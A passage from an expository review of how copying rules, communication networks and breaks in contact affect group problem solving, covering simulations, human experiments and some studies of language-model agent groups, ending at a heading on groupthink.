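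They also checked whether random disturbance could explain the gain, by having agents replace the choices they did not copy with random ones. In fully connected groups, agents that copied one to four choices did better when they kept the rest of their own solution, as in ordinary partial copying, but agents that copied five to thirteen did better with the random replacements.

Campbell and colleagues attribute these results to diversity. Average scores were highest when the group kept a moderate diversity of solutions, and the best level of diversity rose with K. But diversity changed only because the amount and type of copying changed, so the pattern does not prove that diversity itself caused the better scores.

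### Checking before adopting

Simulations in *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) support partial copying on larger problems, with up to 96 decisions. The 100 simulated firms copied only when no single change improved their own solution. When they copied everything from the best firm they could see, they converged towards one solution. The best solution found by any firm scored highest when firms copied each choice with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2.

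Firms gained more when they compared several possible copies and adopted the best one only if it would improve their own payoff. On the most rugged landscapes, this raised the best payoff found by 0.022 to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it added 42 to 93 per cent to the gain from copying without checking. In the puzzle example, an agent that checked all six possible copies would choose R=7 and overtake the leader, whereas an agent that copied at random would have an even chance of making its assignment worse.

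The firms in these tests chose from a shared catalogue of practices common among the top performers. The immediate gain came from checking practices before adopting them, not from the catalogue itself. Firms that adopted its practices without checking did no better than those that copied a peer, and firms that checked different parts of one peer's solution gained about as much as those that checked practices from the catalogue. Checking also has to be reasonably accurate. About half of the gain remained when a firm's estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with the true payoffs, and almost none remained when they were unrelated. Checking was free in the main simulations, but charging firms a plausible price for it did not change the result.

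Checking may also help to preserve variety. In the companion paper *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) measured diversity as the share of firms with distinct configurations. It fell by 0.140 when firms copied part of the best visible peer's solution, and by 0.060 when they chose what suited them from the catalogue. The two groups differed both in where they found practices and in whether they checked them, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much variety checking alone would preserve.

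## Communication networks in simulated groups

The communication network determines which solutions members can see, and therefore which ones they can copy or check. In Carbone and Giannoccaro's conformity model, each additional contact adds to the pressure on a member. In models of payoff-based copying, additional contacts bring good solutions to a member sooner. Changing the network can therefore strengthen or weaken social influence even if every member keeps responding to others by the same rule.

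### Lazer and Friedman's model

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated 100 agents working on the same problem, a moderately rugged NK landscape with 20 decisions. In each round, an agent copied the whole solution of its best-performing contact if that contact had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices at random and kept the change only if its payoff rose.

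These agents always copy a better solution they can see, so the copying probability is effectively 1. Lazer and Friedman varied only who could see whom. In a fully connected network, every discovery is one step from everyone. In a line, where agents see only their immediate neighbors, two agents are 34 steps apart on average, and a discovery at one end takes 99 rounds to reach the other.

The fully connected groups had a higher average payoff at first, but the groups arranged in a line did better in the long run. Lazer and Friedman concluded that efficient networks help in the short run but hurt later because they reduce the diversity of solutions.

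Their scoring may exaggerate the difference. They divided each payoff by the highest on the landscape and raised the result to the eighth power, so a solution worth 90 per cent of the maximum scores only 0.43. This doesn't affect the agents' behaviour, since they only compare payoffs, but it favours a few excellent solutions over many good ones. A group with every member at 90 per cent averages 0.43, while one with half its members at 100 per cent and half at 80 averages 0.58. However, Herrmann and colleagues found the same short-run and long-run order when they counted how often at least one agent found the best solution, so the result does not depend on this scoring.

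### Why slow spread preserves alternatives

A small version of the bicycle problem shows the mechanism. Nine designers follow Lazer and Friedman's rule. The first holds the 0.7 design (+, −, +), and the other eight hold (+, −, −), which scores 0.3. From the 0.3 design, a larger battery leads to the 0.9 design, a lighter frame leads to the 0.7 design, and a weaker motor brings no gain.

If all eight members can see each other's designs, they all copy the 0.7 design in the first round. The search then ends because no single change improves that design.

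If the designers sit in a line, only the second one sees the 0.7 design and copies it. The other seven see nothing better than their own designs, so each tries a change, with a one in three chance of finding the 0.9 design. The chance that at least one of them finds it in this round is 94 per cent. Once one does, the 0.9 design spreads along the line in both directions, and designers with the 0.7 design switch as soon as a neighbour has the better one.

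The table gives the expected average payoff of the nine designers, and adds a group with no contact at all.

| | No contact | Line | Everyone connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| After one round | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| After two rounds | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Long run | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The line does best in the end because it delays copying without preventing it. Some designers without contact also find the 0.9 design, but about half get stuck at 0.7 and never learn of the better one.

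The starting position in this example favors the line. If the first designer had held the 0.9 design, the connected group would have finished in one round and the line would have caught up later. Slow spread helps when the early leader is likely to be on a mediocre peak and other members can still find a higher one.

### Problem difficulty

Whether those two conditions hold depends on the landscape. Herrmann and colleagues kept Lazer and Friedman's 100 agents and 20 decisions but varied K from 0 to 19, with 100 random landscapes for each value and 100 runs on each landscape. They compared the line with the fully connected network. The line had a clear long-run advantage only at intermediate values of K, and the difference shrank towards zero at both extremes.

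They found the same pattern when the agents solved travelling salesperson problems with 1 to 20 cities. Their explanation is that a group can solve an easy problem however its members communicate, while on a very hard problem, seeing other members' good solutions doesn't help an agent find the best one.

This pattern arises partly because the measure counts only complete successes. On the smoothest landscapes, nearly every group finds the best configuration, and no network can improve on that. At K = 19, a landscape has about 50,000 local optima, so 100 agents will seldom find the highest one in any network. The two networks could still differ in how good their second-best solutions are, but this measure would not show it.

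### Group size

Group size also matters. In *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, Fontanari and Rodrigues used the imitative-search model, in which agents copy one choice at a time from their best contact and otherwise make random changes. They placed the agents on a ring, varied how many neighbours each could copy from, and set the copying probability c to 0.5.

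On a smooth landscape with 12 decisions, more contacts always shortened the search. On a rugged one (K = 4, with 52 local optima besides the best configuration), the effect of contacts depended on the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Effect of more contacts on the rugged landscape |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 10 | Helpful, and full connection is best |
| About 20 to 2,000 | Harmful, and with more than 15 contacts the group does much worse than agents searching alone |
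| More than 4,096 | Helpful again |

In the last row, groups have more agents than there are configurations, so at least one agent almost certainly starts near the best configuration. The group benefits when the others learn of that agent's configuration quickly.

Lazer and Friedman's groups of 100 fall within the range where sparse networks help, so their result gives little reason to restrict communication in a committee of seven. Fontanari and Rodrigues found that small, fully connected groups needed the fewest turns, summed over all agents. They concluded that choosing the right group size matters more than choosing the right number of contacts. When c is above 0.98, the best size is two agents.

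### The pattern of contacts

Two networks with the same number of links can spread information at very different speeds. Fontanari and Rodrigues compared a chain with a star, in which all other agents are linked only to one central agent. Both have one link fewer than there are agents. On the smooth landscape, the star was faster in groups of up to about 200. In larger groups, the centre became a bottleneck, because a discovery can reach the others only if the central agent picks it up in time. On the rugged landscape, the star worked well in small groups but failed in groups of more than about 30, because once the central agent reached a local optimum, it drew everyone else there.

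Reia, Herrmann and Fontanari (2016), in *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes*, isolated the effect of the pattern more strictly by giving every group 16 agents with three contacts each and varying only the arrangement of the links. The average distance between two agents ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps across the four networks. They tested each network on the same 100 landscapes per level of ruggedness, and every landscape involved 16 decisions.

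All four networks did equally well on smooth landscapes. On rugged landscapes, the two with long distances between agents did better, but only when agents copied often. The best network had a central agent connecting three tightly knit clusters. Its average distance was 3.35 steps, which was not the longest of the four. Reia and colleagues suggest that the clusters may explain its advantage, since they allow separate lines of search, but with only four networks this remains a conjecture.

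They also found that the best copying probability falls towards zero as the landscape becomes more rugged. On completely random landscapes, the agents did best when they did not copy at all. The network made hardly any difference at low copying probabilities, so a group that can adjust how often its members copy has less to gain from redesigning its network.

### Semi-isolated subgroups

Many organisations consist of clusters, such as teams and departments. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, asked how many links there should be between these clusters. They extended March's model of organisational learning by removing the organisational code and letting members learn directly from one another.

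Each member holds 100 beliefs about the world. A belief can be +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), while the truth is always +1 or −1. The beliefs form 20 blocks of five, and a block earns 5 points if all five beliefs are correct and nothing otherwise. Members identify the contacts who score higher than they do, then adopt the majority belief among those contacts on each question with a probability of 0.3. This rule combines payoff-based copying with majority influence.

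The members start in subgroups of seven, with almost no links between subgroups. Fang and colleagues then rewire each link to a random member of the organisation with probability β. (The organisation has 280 members in their text but 1,000 in the appendix.) At β = 0.1, about a tenth of the links connect different subgroups. At β = 1, the subgroups have disappeared.

The final score, averaged over 100 runs, was highest at a β of about 0.1 and declined as β rose towards 1. More cross-group links made the organisation learn faster but wiped out differences in belief sooner. When everyone was connected to everyone, the average score was only 36.7 out of 100. Nearly isolated subgroups also did worse than semi-isolated ones, because they kept their differences for a long time but had too few links to make use of them. When Fang and colleagues cut all links between subgroups, the score was close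 to zero.

That last result depends on the assumption that members of this organisation never try out beliefs of their own, which makes isolation look worse than it need be. They can only recombine beliefs that somebody held at the start. A random set of beliefs gets a given block right with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Between them, the seven members of a subgroup start with, on average, less than one of the twenty blocks right, so an isolated subgroup has almost nothing to learn from. Lazer and Friedman's agents, by contrast, can still climb to a local optimum on their own.

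The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that a moderate number of cross-group links remained best across a wide range of problem complexity, staff turnover and environmental change. This seems to conflict with Herrmann and colleagues, who found that the network mattered only on problems of intermediate difficulty. The difference may arise because the 2010 model has no individual search. If nobody can rediscover a correct belief once the organisation has lost it, early agreement is harmful even on an easy problem, as it was in March's model.

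In recent simulations, groups of language models also did best with an intermediate number of links. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks worked best, and another by Qian and colleagues in which irregular networks outperformed regular ones. But language models can exchange arguments as well as finished solutions, so these results do not show that the sparse networks performed better because they preserved alternative solutions.

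### Members with different skills

In all the models so far, a solution has the same payoff for everyone. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2023), in *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning*, dropped this assumption. They divided 1,000 agents into equal classes with different skills and gave each class its own NK landscape, so a solution that suits a mathematician might be of little use to a linguist. Each agent copied the contact whose solution would give it the highest payoff, if that solution was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a single change to its own solution.

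On simple problems (N = 15, K = 0), all groups eventually reached the maximum payoff, but diverse groups took longer in every network. On complex problems (K = 7), uniform groups ended with higher payoffs than groups with 20 skill classes when the average number of contacts was four, but the diverse groups did better with 40 contacts. The best number of skill classes rose with the number of contacts.

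Baumann and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of diversity. It makes it harder for good solutions to spread, since agents disagree about which ones are good. It also helps agents escape local optima, because one agent's peak may lie on a slope for another, who can copy the solution and keep climbing. Diversity further slows the already slow spread of solutions in a sparse network, but in a dense one it keeps agents searching when uniform agents would settle on a single peak too soon.

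Dense contact therefore does less harm in a group whose members want different things from a solution. But the model scores each agent by how valuable its own solution is to it, and the agents never have to agree. A team designing a single bicycle has to settle on one version, so the benefit of differing preferences may not carry over to joint decisions.

### Scientists choosing between two methods

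Philosophers of science have debated a similar effect in a problem with no landscape. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who share experimental results, and found that in some contexts a community is more reliable, though slower, when its members know less about one another's results. Suppose the better of two medical treatments does badly in a few early trials by chance. If every doctor hears of these trials, all may abandon the treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this benefit of limited contact is not robust to changes in the model's parameters. According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they found it only in hard problems, where it is difficult to tell which option is better. In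 the preprint of their paper, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor call reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. Their criticism does not transfer directly to Lazer and Friedman's model. More contact gives Zollman's scientists more data, which usually improves their judgement. Lazer and Friedman's agents already know exactly how good each solution is, so more contact only lets them copy sooner.

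### Following the best member or the majority

In Lazer and Friedman's model, all agents follow the best member they can see, and inefficient networks outperform efficient ones. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic found that this order reverses when agents follow the majority instead.

The simulations had 100 agents search landscapes with 15 decisions for 200 rounds. In each round, an agent looked at the solutions of a few randomly chosen contacts, three in the main comparison. Under the best-member rule, it considered the solution with the highest payoff among them. Under the majority rule, it considered the most common one, or none if all three were different. Under both rules, the agent adopted the solution only if it had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one decision and kept the change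 if its payoff rose.

Barkoczi and Galesic tested both rules in ten networks. One was fully connected, and in the other nine each agent had 19 contacts, arranged to spread information quickly or slowly. They measured a network's efficiency by its diameter, the largest number of steps separating any two agents. On complex landscapes (K = 7), the correlation between diameter and final average payoff was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under the majority rule. Agents who followed the best member did better in slow networks, while those who followed the majority did better in fast ones. The exact correlations deserve little weight because they come from ten networks, several of which have the same diameter.

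The reversal happens because the two rules spread solutions at very different speeds. Suppose a new solution is better than all others in a large group, and an agent looks at three random members. The following chances come from simple probability, assuming no other solution appears twice among the three.

| Share of members who hold the new solution | Chance of picking it up under the best-member rule | Chance under the majority rule |
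| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

A solution that only a few members hold spreads about twenty times faster under the best-member rule in the first row. That rule quickly drives everyone to a single local optimum, so a slow network helps by giving agents more time to search. Under the majority rule, most agents find no majority early on and keep searching by themselves. They already explore a great deal, so a fast network helps by spreading the good solutions they find. Barkoczi and Galesic conclude that a group does best when either the rule or the network promotes exploration and the other promotes exploitation.

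On the smooth landscape, every group found the best configuration, and groups using the best-member rule found it fastest. On complex landscapes, the best-member rule did better in the short run, but the majority rule with a sample of three ended with the higher average payoff in all ten networks. Under both rules, long-run results were worse when agents looked at nine contacts instead of three, because they found good solutions to copy too early and explored less. A small sample therefore weakens social influence much as a sparse network does.

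This may help explain why Mason and Watts, in a web-based experiment with human participants, found that efficient networks did better, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that the participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared. They also reproduced the reversal on the type of landscape that Mason and Watts had used. However, they did not know what rule the participants followed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

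Barkoczi and Galesic call their majority rule "conformity", but unlike in Carbone and Giannoccaro's model of conformity, an agent never adopts a popular solution that scores lower than its own. If five of six bicycle designers hold the 0.7 design and the sixth holds the 0.9 design, the sixth keeps the 0.9 design under the majority rule. But the other five cannot learn from the sixth, because any three colleagues they look at include at least two with the 0.7 design. A solution found by one member spreads under the majority rule only after other members have found it too.

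Fast networks may not help members who want to match their contacts regardless of the payoff. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models scientists who choose between two or more actions and, all else being equal, prefer to act as their neighbours do. The results depended on the network, but this preference generally made it harder for the community to reach an accurate consensus, and in some cases it permanently split the community into groups with different beliefs and actions.

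## Experiments on shared search

In an experiment with people, researchers control only who can see whose work and when, and participants decide how to use what they see, whereas in a simulation the modeller sets members' responses in advance. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) came closest to comparing no, moderate and strong social influence among people solving a combinatorial problem.

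### Breaks in contact

The participants worked in groups of three on travelling salesperson problems with 25 cities. In each of 17 rounds, every member had 50 seconds to enter a complete route by clicking. Members in constant contact saw the others' latest routes and their lengths in every round after the first. Members in intermittent contact saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and members of the remaining groups never saw them. Each member earned 50 cents for every round in which they found a shortest route, whatever the others did, so nobody had a financial reason to agree.

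| | No contact | Intermittent contact | Constant contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in which the group found a shortest route | 44.1% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| Different routes tried per group | 30.5 | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| Share of rounds that members spent close to a solution | 8.0% | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| Chance of improving from there | 7.1% | 8.9% | 2.9% |

"Close" here means that only two or three of a member's 25 links were wrong and that nobody in the group had yet found a shortest route.

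Constant contact made groups less likely to find a shortest route. After adjusting for the map and for members' pretest scores, Bernstein and colleagues estimated the odds to be about 60 per cent lower than under intermittent contact. Their standard error implies a reduction of anywhere from 8 to 82 per cent, so its size is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. The best route a group found was also longer under constant contact. Intermittent contact and no contact did not differ reliably on either measure.

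The treatments ranked differently when route lengths were averaged over all members and rounds. Isolated members did worst. The amount by which their routes exceeded the shortest length was typically about 40 per cent larger than for members with intermittent contact. Constant and intermittent contact gave similar averages because weak solvers could copy better routes under both.

Intermittent contact matched isolation on the quality of the best solution and constant contact on the average quality of solutions, but it did not clearly beat isolation on the first measure or constant contact on the second. Moderate influence was therefore best only for a group that cares about both measures.

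Isolated groups did much better in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment than in Carbone and Giannoccaro's simulations, probably because of the scoring. One good member was enough for a group to score well, since members didn't have to produce a joint route by voting link by link. This fits the earlier argument about fairer baselines.

The lower rows of the table suggest how constant contact harmed the search. Under constant contact, members got close to a solution more often, but then mostly stayed where they were. Members improved from a close position in about 0.9 per cent of all rounds under intermittent contact, and in 0.5 to 0.6 per cent under the other two treatments (the product of the last two rows).

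Even leading members, who had no better route to copy, improved most when contact resumed after a break. They made their routes more like the others', which by then contained more correct links that their own lacked. As in the simulations of partial copying, a route that is worse overall can still contain links worth copying.

Bernstein and colleagues attribute the benefits of intermittent contact to the alternation between working alone and seeing others' work. Their design does not fully separate this from the amount of contact, because members saw the others' routes 16 times under constant contact and 5 times under intermittent contact. A group that saw them in five consecutive rounds would be a useful control. The leaders' gains after breaks favour the timing explanation, as does a 2020 study by Almaatouq and colleagues, which Hemmatian and colleagues cite. In that study, networks that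 gradually grew denser could beat any fixed network because members explored alone before pooling their findings.

The benefit of breaks disappeared in a second set of trials, where the software saved each member's best route and let them reload it with one click. Saving routes reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29 per cent and improved the average route. With this feature, groups found a shortest route in 38 to 39 per cent of trials under all three treatments. People who can always return to their own best solution seem to explore less, much like people who can always see everyone else's. Since most office software saves earlier work, breaks may help ordinary teams less than the main result suggests.

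Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from breaks in interaction on smooth problems, which need little exploration, or on problems so rugged that part of a neighbour's solution is worthless without the rest. Nobody seems to have published a replication of their experiment with new participants.

### Fast and slow networks

Other experimenters kept participants in constant contact and varied the network connecting them. Lazer and Friedman's simulation had predicted that networks that spread information slowly would do better in the long run. Mason and Watts tested this in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 and found that faster networks did better (*Collaborative learning in networks*, 2012).

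The participants searched a hidden two-dimensional map for its highest point. In each of 15 rounds, they picked a pair of coordinates, learned the payoff there, and saw their contacts' choices and payoffs. A map with two coordinates is simpler than a problem with a dozen interlocking choices, but it can also have several peaks. Everyone had three contacts in all eight networks, but the average distance between members ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups with shorter average distances earned more, even on complex maps.

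He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of these games. The average payoff fell by 4.65 points for each additional step of average distance, or almost 8 points between the fastest network and the slowest. But the games used only eight networks, which weakens the evidence about networks in general. When He and colleagues treated each network as a single data point, the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

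Data science competitions gave the opposite result. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), participants looked for better statistical models in 16 competitions, run as eight pairs. Each pair used the same problem, with a fast network in one competition and a slow network in the other. The slow network did better in all eight pairs, on both the best solution and the average. If the network made no difference, the chance of the slow one doing better in all eight would be 1 in 256.

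The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that participants copied differently. In the competition, participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, as Lazer and Friedman's agents do. Mason and Watts's participants copied partially and noisily, which kept their groups varied. He and colleagues calculated that the average distance between two members' choices fell from 43 grid cells to 10 over the game, so the groups never fully converged. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, changing the copying rule produced the same reversal. The explanation has not been fully tested, because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to different copying rules as well as different networks.

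The deadline may matter too. Lazer and Friedman's fast networks also did better at first, and Mason and Watts added up the payoffs from all 15 rounds, which favors groups that find a good solution early.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, point instead to clustering, or how far a member's contacts are also connected to one another. Lazer and Friedman's fastest network was completely clustered because everyone was connected to everyone. In Mason and Watts's experiment, where everyone had three contacts, the slow networks were more clustered. In both studies, clustering went with less exploration. This may be because people adopt an untried solution more readily when several of their contacts already hold it, which happens more often in a clustered network.

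An older experiment, reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), fits this explanation less well. Participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with cliques did better on problems that rewarded broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. Cliques can apparently both make their members more alike and shield them from the rest of the group, and the balance between these effects may depend on the task.

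Simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) show that the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's findings and those of Mason and Watts can arise from a difference in whether group members copy finished solutions or work on solutions together.

### Gathering facts and proposing answers

In all these experiments, participants learn the score of a solution as soon as they try it. Shore and colleagues instead studied a task in which people first had to find the facts and never learned for certain whether they were right. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, and what, where and when they would strike. Each member could search a collection of 69 to 83 clues once a minute, pass clues to their contacts and look up their contacts' current answers. Members earned 15 cents a minute for each of the four questions they currently had right.

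Shore and colleagues analyzed 51 runs with 352 people, many of whom took part more than once. They assigned each run to one of four networks. The two highly clustered networks were a "caveman" network of four linked cliques and a hierarchy of four cliques. The other two were a rewired caveman network, in which shortcuts replaced some of the links within cliques, and a ring in which everyone had two contacts.

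Clustering helped groups gather facts. Members of the caveman network searched no more than members of the rewired one, but they less often found a clue that somebody else already had, presumably because they knew what their contacts had found. Clustering also narrowed the range of answers. The caveman groups proposed about 35 different answers per run, compared with about 41 for the rewired and ring groups. Members in clustered positions copied their contacts' answers more often, and the answers they copied were more likely to be wrong.

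Overall, the caveman groups earned the most. In the fitted model, they earned about $3.92 a minute as a group on their first attempt at the first set of clues, out of a possible $9.60. The rewired groups earned 36 cents a minute less, and the ring groups 66 cents less. The ring groups are a poor test of clustering because their members also had fewer contacts. The rewired groups allow a better comparison because their members had about as many contacts as those in the caveman groups (3.6 against 3.5), but the 36-cent difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

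Contact can increase exploration when people use it to avoid repeating each other's work. The simulated members in the conformity and copying models never divide up the search like this. Shore and colleagues suggest that a team could share its raw information freely while members keep their working theories to themselves. They also warn that the gain from clustering depends on the task. Their task depended heavily on finding clues, and a greater variety of answers did little to raise earnings. On a problem where the facts are known but hard to combine, the loss of variety in answers could outweigh the benefit of better search.

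### Combining separate discoveries

Contact may also be harmful if it leads everyone to pursue the same line of work. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied this with a task in which the best solutions combine earlier discoveries. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six used six ingredients to look for a cure for a virus, and the most effective treatments required two intermediate discoveries. According to the review *Collective minds*, all six members of the fully connected groups worked in contact throughout, while the partly connected groups worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice.

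The partly connected groups produced more varied solutions, and Derex and Boyd attribute their success to this variety. *The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58 per cent of members reached the most complex innovations under partial contact and none did under full contact. The 58 per cent may refer to groups rather than members, since it equals 7 out of 12, and 12 groups would have been partly connected if the 24 groups were split evenly. The difference is large, but it probably rests on only about a dozen groups in each condition.

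The task favours separation by design, because a group that improves only one of the two intermediate discoveries can never reach the best treatments. Many real inventions have this structure, but some design problems may have one good solution that a single line of work can reach. Separation helps only if the lines of work are later combined. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, cites modelling in which an intermediate number of connections was best, because solutions became alike when there were too many connections and nobody combined them when there were too few. Fang and colleagues' semi-isolated subgroups did best for the same reason.

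### What people choose to copy

The conflict over networks depends largely on how people copy, which some experiments measured directly. Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2013), in *Social Learning Strategies in Networked Groups*, used a game in which players assembled a team of creatures. Some pairs earned bonus points and others lost points, so each creature's value depended on the rest of the team. Players could see and copy one another's teams.

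*Learning along with others*, a summary of this line of research, reports that people in such games copied solutions that had high scores, were popular or gaining popularity, or were similar to their own. They also copied more in the early rounds. Human copying thus combines payoff-based copying and conformity, whereas most simulations use one or the other. The preference for similar solutions probably makes copying less disruptive, because a similar team clashes less with what the player has already built, but it also makes a jump to a distant peak less likely.

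Players who copied often tended to score well, as did players in groups where others copied often. These correlations do not show that more copying would help any given group. In the creature game, hiding the other players' scores made people explore more, but average performance fell. Wisdom and colleagues' players therefore seem to have gained from contact largely because they could see which solutions were good. Members in Carbone and Giannoccaro's model never see this.

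How strongly people conform also depends on their circumstances. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019), in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, had 699 people online choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The task was not combinatorial, since each option had its own payoff. They varied the difficulty of the task and the size of the group, then estimated how much weight participants gave to others' choices (σ in the formula introduced earlier) and how much extra weight they gave to the majority (θ).

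People favoured the majority more strongly when the task was harder, and relied more on others' choices in larger groups. Large groups facing an uncertain task were therefore the most likely to herd towards a bad option. The effect of group size somewhat supports the 2015 version of Carbone and Giannoccaro's model, in which each colleague adds pressure, over the later versions, which divide the pressure by the number of contacts. But it does not show that pressure grows in proportion to the number of colleagues.

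Language models also conform most on hard tasks. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models on questions each had answered correctly alone, this time showing them seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Within each model, conformity tended to be highest on the tasks that other models found hardest, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. If the pattern carries over to combinatorial problems, groups will converge fastest on the problems with the most local optima, where they can get stuck.

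### Language models in Mason and Watts's networks

In July 2026, He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's design with groups of 16 language-model agents, each a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agents played on the same eight networks for 15 rounds, on 60 new maps. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own total payoff and was shown the full history of its three neighbours.

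Under the standard instructions, the network made no clear difference. Agents picked the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so neighbours had nothing new to tell one another after the first round. In a second version, He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to pick their first point at random. Agents in faster networks then earned significantly more, and the average payoff fell by 1.37 points per additional step of distance.

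That sentence raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, while the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points. It also raised the share of games in which the group found a point worth at least 99 out of 100 from 25–54 per cent to 62–76 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the map. For these groups, variety at the start mattered far more than how quickly discoveries spread.

It is less certain that the random start made the network matter. Without it, the estimated slope was also negative, at −0.41, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two slopes differ by 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.94 if the estimates are treated as independent, so one could easily be significant and the other not even if the true effects were the same.

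The network also changed only how soon agents reached good points. Its effect had disappeared by the final round in both versions, because nearly all agents had gathered in one small region. Two agents ended an average of 2 or 3 cells apart, compared with 10 in the human groups.

Agents chose a point within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice in 77 per cent of cases under the standard instructions and 86 per cent with the random start, compared with 54 per cent for people. This measure overstates copying once a group has converged, because it also counts an agent that stays put next to its neighbours. The correlation between how much individuals copied and how much they earned is more informative. It was 0.69 among people but only 0.25 among agents with the standard instructions, so these agents seem to have followed their neighbours with little regard to payoff.

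He and colleagues compared the language models with programs that fitted a statistical model of the map to every result available to them, including their neighbours'. These programs found a point worth at least 99 in 91 to 99 per cent of games, and they too earned more in faster networks. A neighbour's bad result is also useful to such a program, because it shows where not to look. Slower networks were not better here, even on the most rugged maps, and none of the agents did relatively better in them as the maps became harder.

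The experiment used one model, gpt-oss-120b, and one wording of the instructions. The model is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Its agents tended to start in the centre, but agents using other models may not.

### Experiments that vary the strength of influence

The human experiments on shared search vary what members can see. Bernstein and colleagues varied how often members saw others' solutions, while Mason and Watts, Shore and colleagues, and Derex and Boyd varied whose work they saw. Participants still decided how much weight to give what they saw. Toyokawa and colleagues estimated that weight from people's choices but did not set it, so none of these experiments tests βJ directly. An experimenter could test it more directly by paying members a bonus for agreeing and varying its size, but none of these experiments did so on a combinatorial problem.

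Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, gave participants a strong reason to agree. Groups of 7 to 10 people steered avatars around a virtual landscape and had 100 seconds to gather on the largest of four sites, without speaking. They earned money only if everyone stood on the largest site, and more if they got there sooner. Over 554 trials, groups agreed 469 times and chose the correct site in 412 of those.

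Groups were slower and less accurate when the comparisons were harder. In hard trials where everyone could see all four sites from a distance, groups reached correct agreements sooner than wrong ones, so quick agreement was not a sign of carelessness. But Coucke and colleagues rewarded speed in every trial and did not vary the pressure to agree, so this result does not show that more pressure would be harmless.

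In some trials, the experimenters secretly told two members which site was the largest. These groups succeeded 98 per cent of the time, whatever the difficulty. The informed members were less swayed by the others, who followed them without knowing which members were informed. Knowledge spreads in much the same way in Carbone and Giannoccaro's model. However, the groups in the experiment had only four options and no interlocking choices, so they faced no risk of combining incompatible parts.

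With language models, researchers can directly set how much weight agents give to their own judgements and to their neighbours'. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 published claims were true. A formula combined each agent's own judgement, given weight α, with its neighbours' judgements, each given weight 1 − α, and also weighted the judgements by stated confidence. In fully connected groups of GPT-4o agents, final accuracy changed with α.

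| Self-weight α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Accuracy peaked at α = 0.75 in all 15 combinations of three models and five levels of contact. Each neighbour adds its own weight, so the total influence on an agent at this α depends on how many neighbours it has. With six equally confident neighbours, an agent's own judgement makes up only a third of the total, and with two it makes up 60 per cent. The best total amount of influence therefore differed a good deal between networks with the same best α.

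The peak is also shallow. In 11 of the 15 combinations, the best setting beat the next best by one percentage point. The next best was usually α = 1, which Han and colleagues call fully independent, though agents at that setting probably still influenced each other. Under the formula, an agent with α = 1 never changes its judgement, yet fully connected groups at that setting took about three rounds on average to reach consensus. The agents must have changed their minds in some way the formula does not capture, perhaps through the text they exchanged, so α controlled only part of the influence between them.

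## Cohesion, dissent and distrust in working teams

Working teams differ in how close their members are, how often they talk and how much they disagree. If moderate influence is best outside the laboratory too, teams in the middle of these ranges should do better than either quarrelsome or harmonious ones. Researchers have spent decades looking for this pattern, partly because of a famous theory that harmony itself is dangerous.

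### Groupthink

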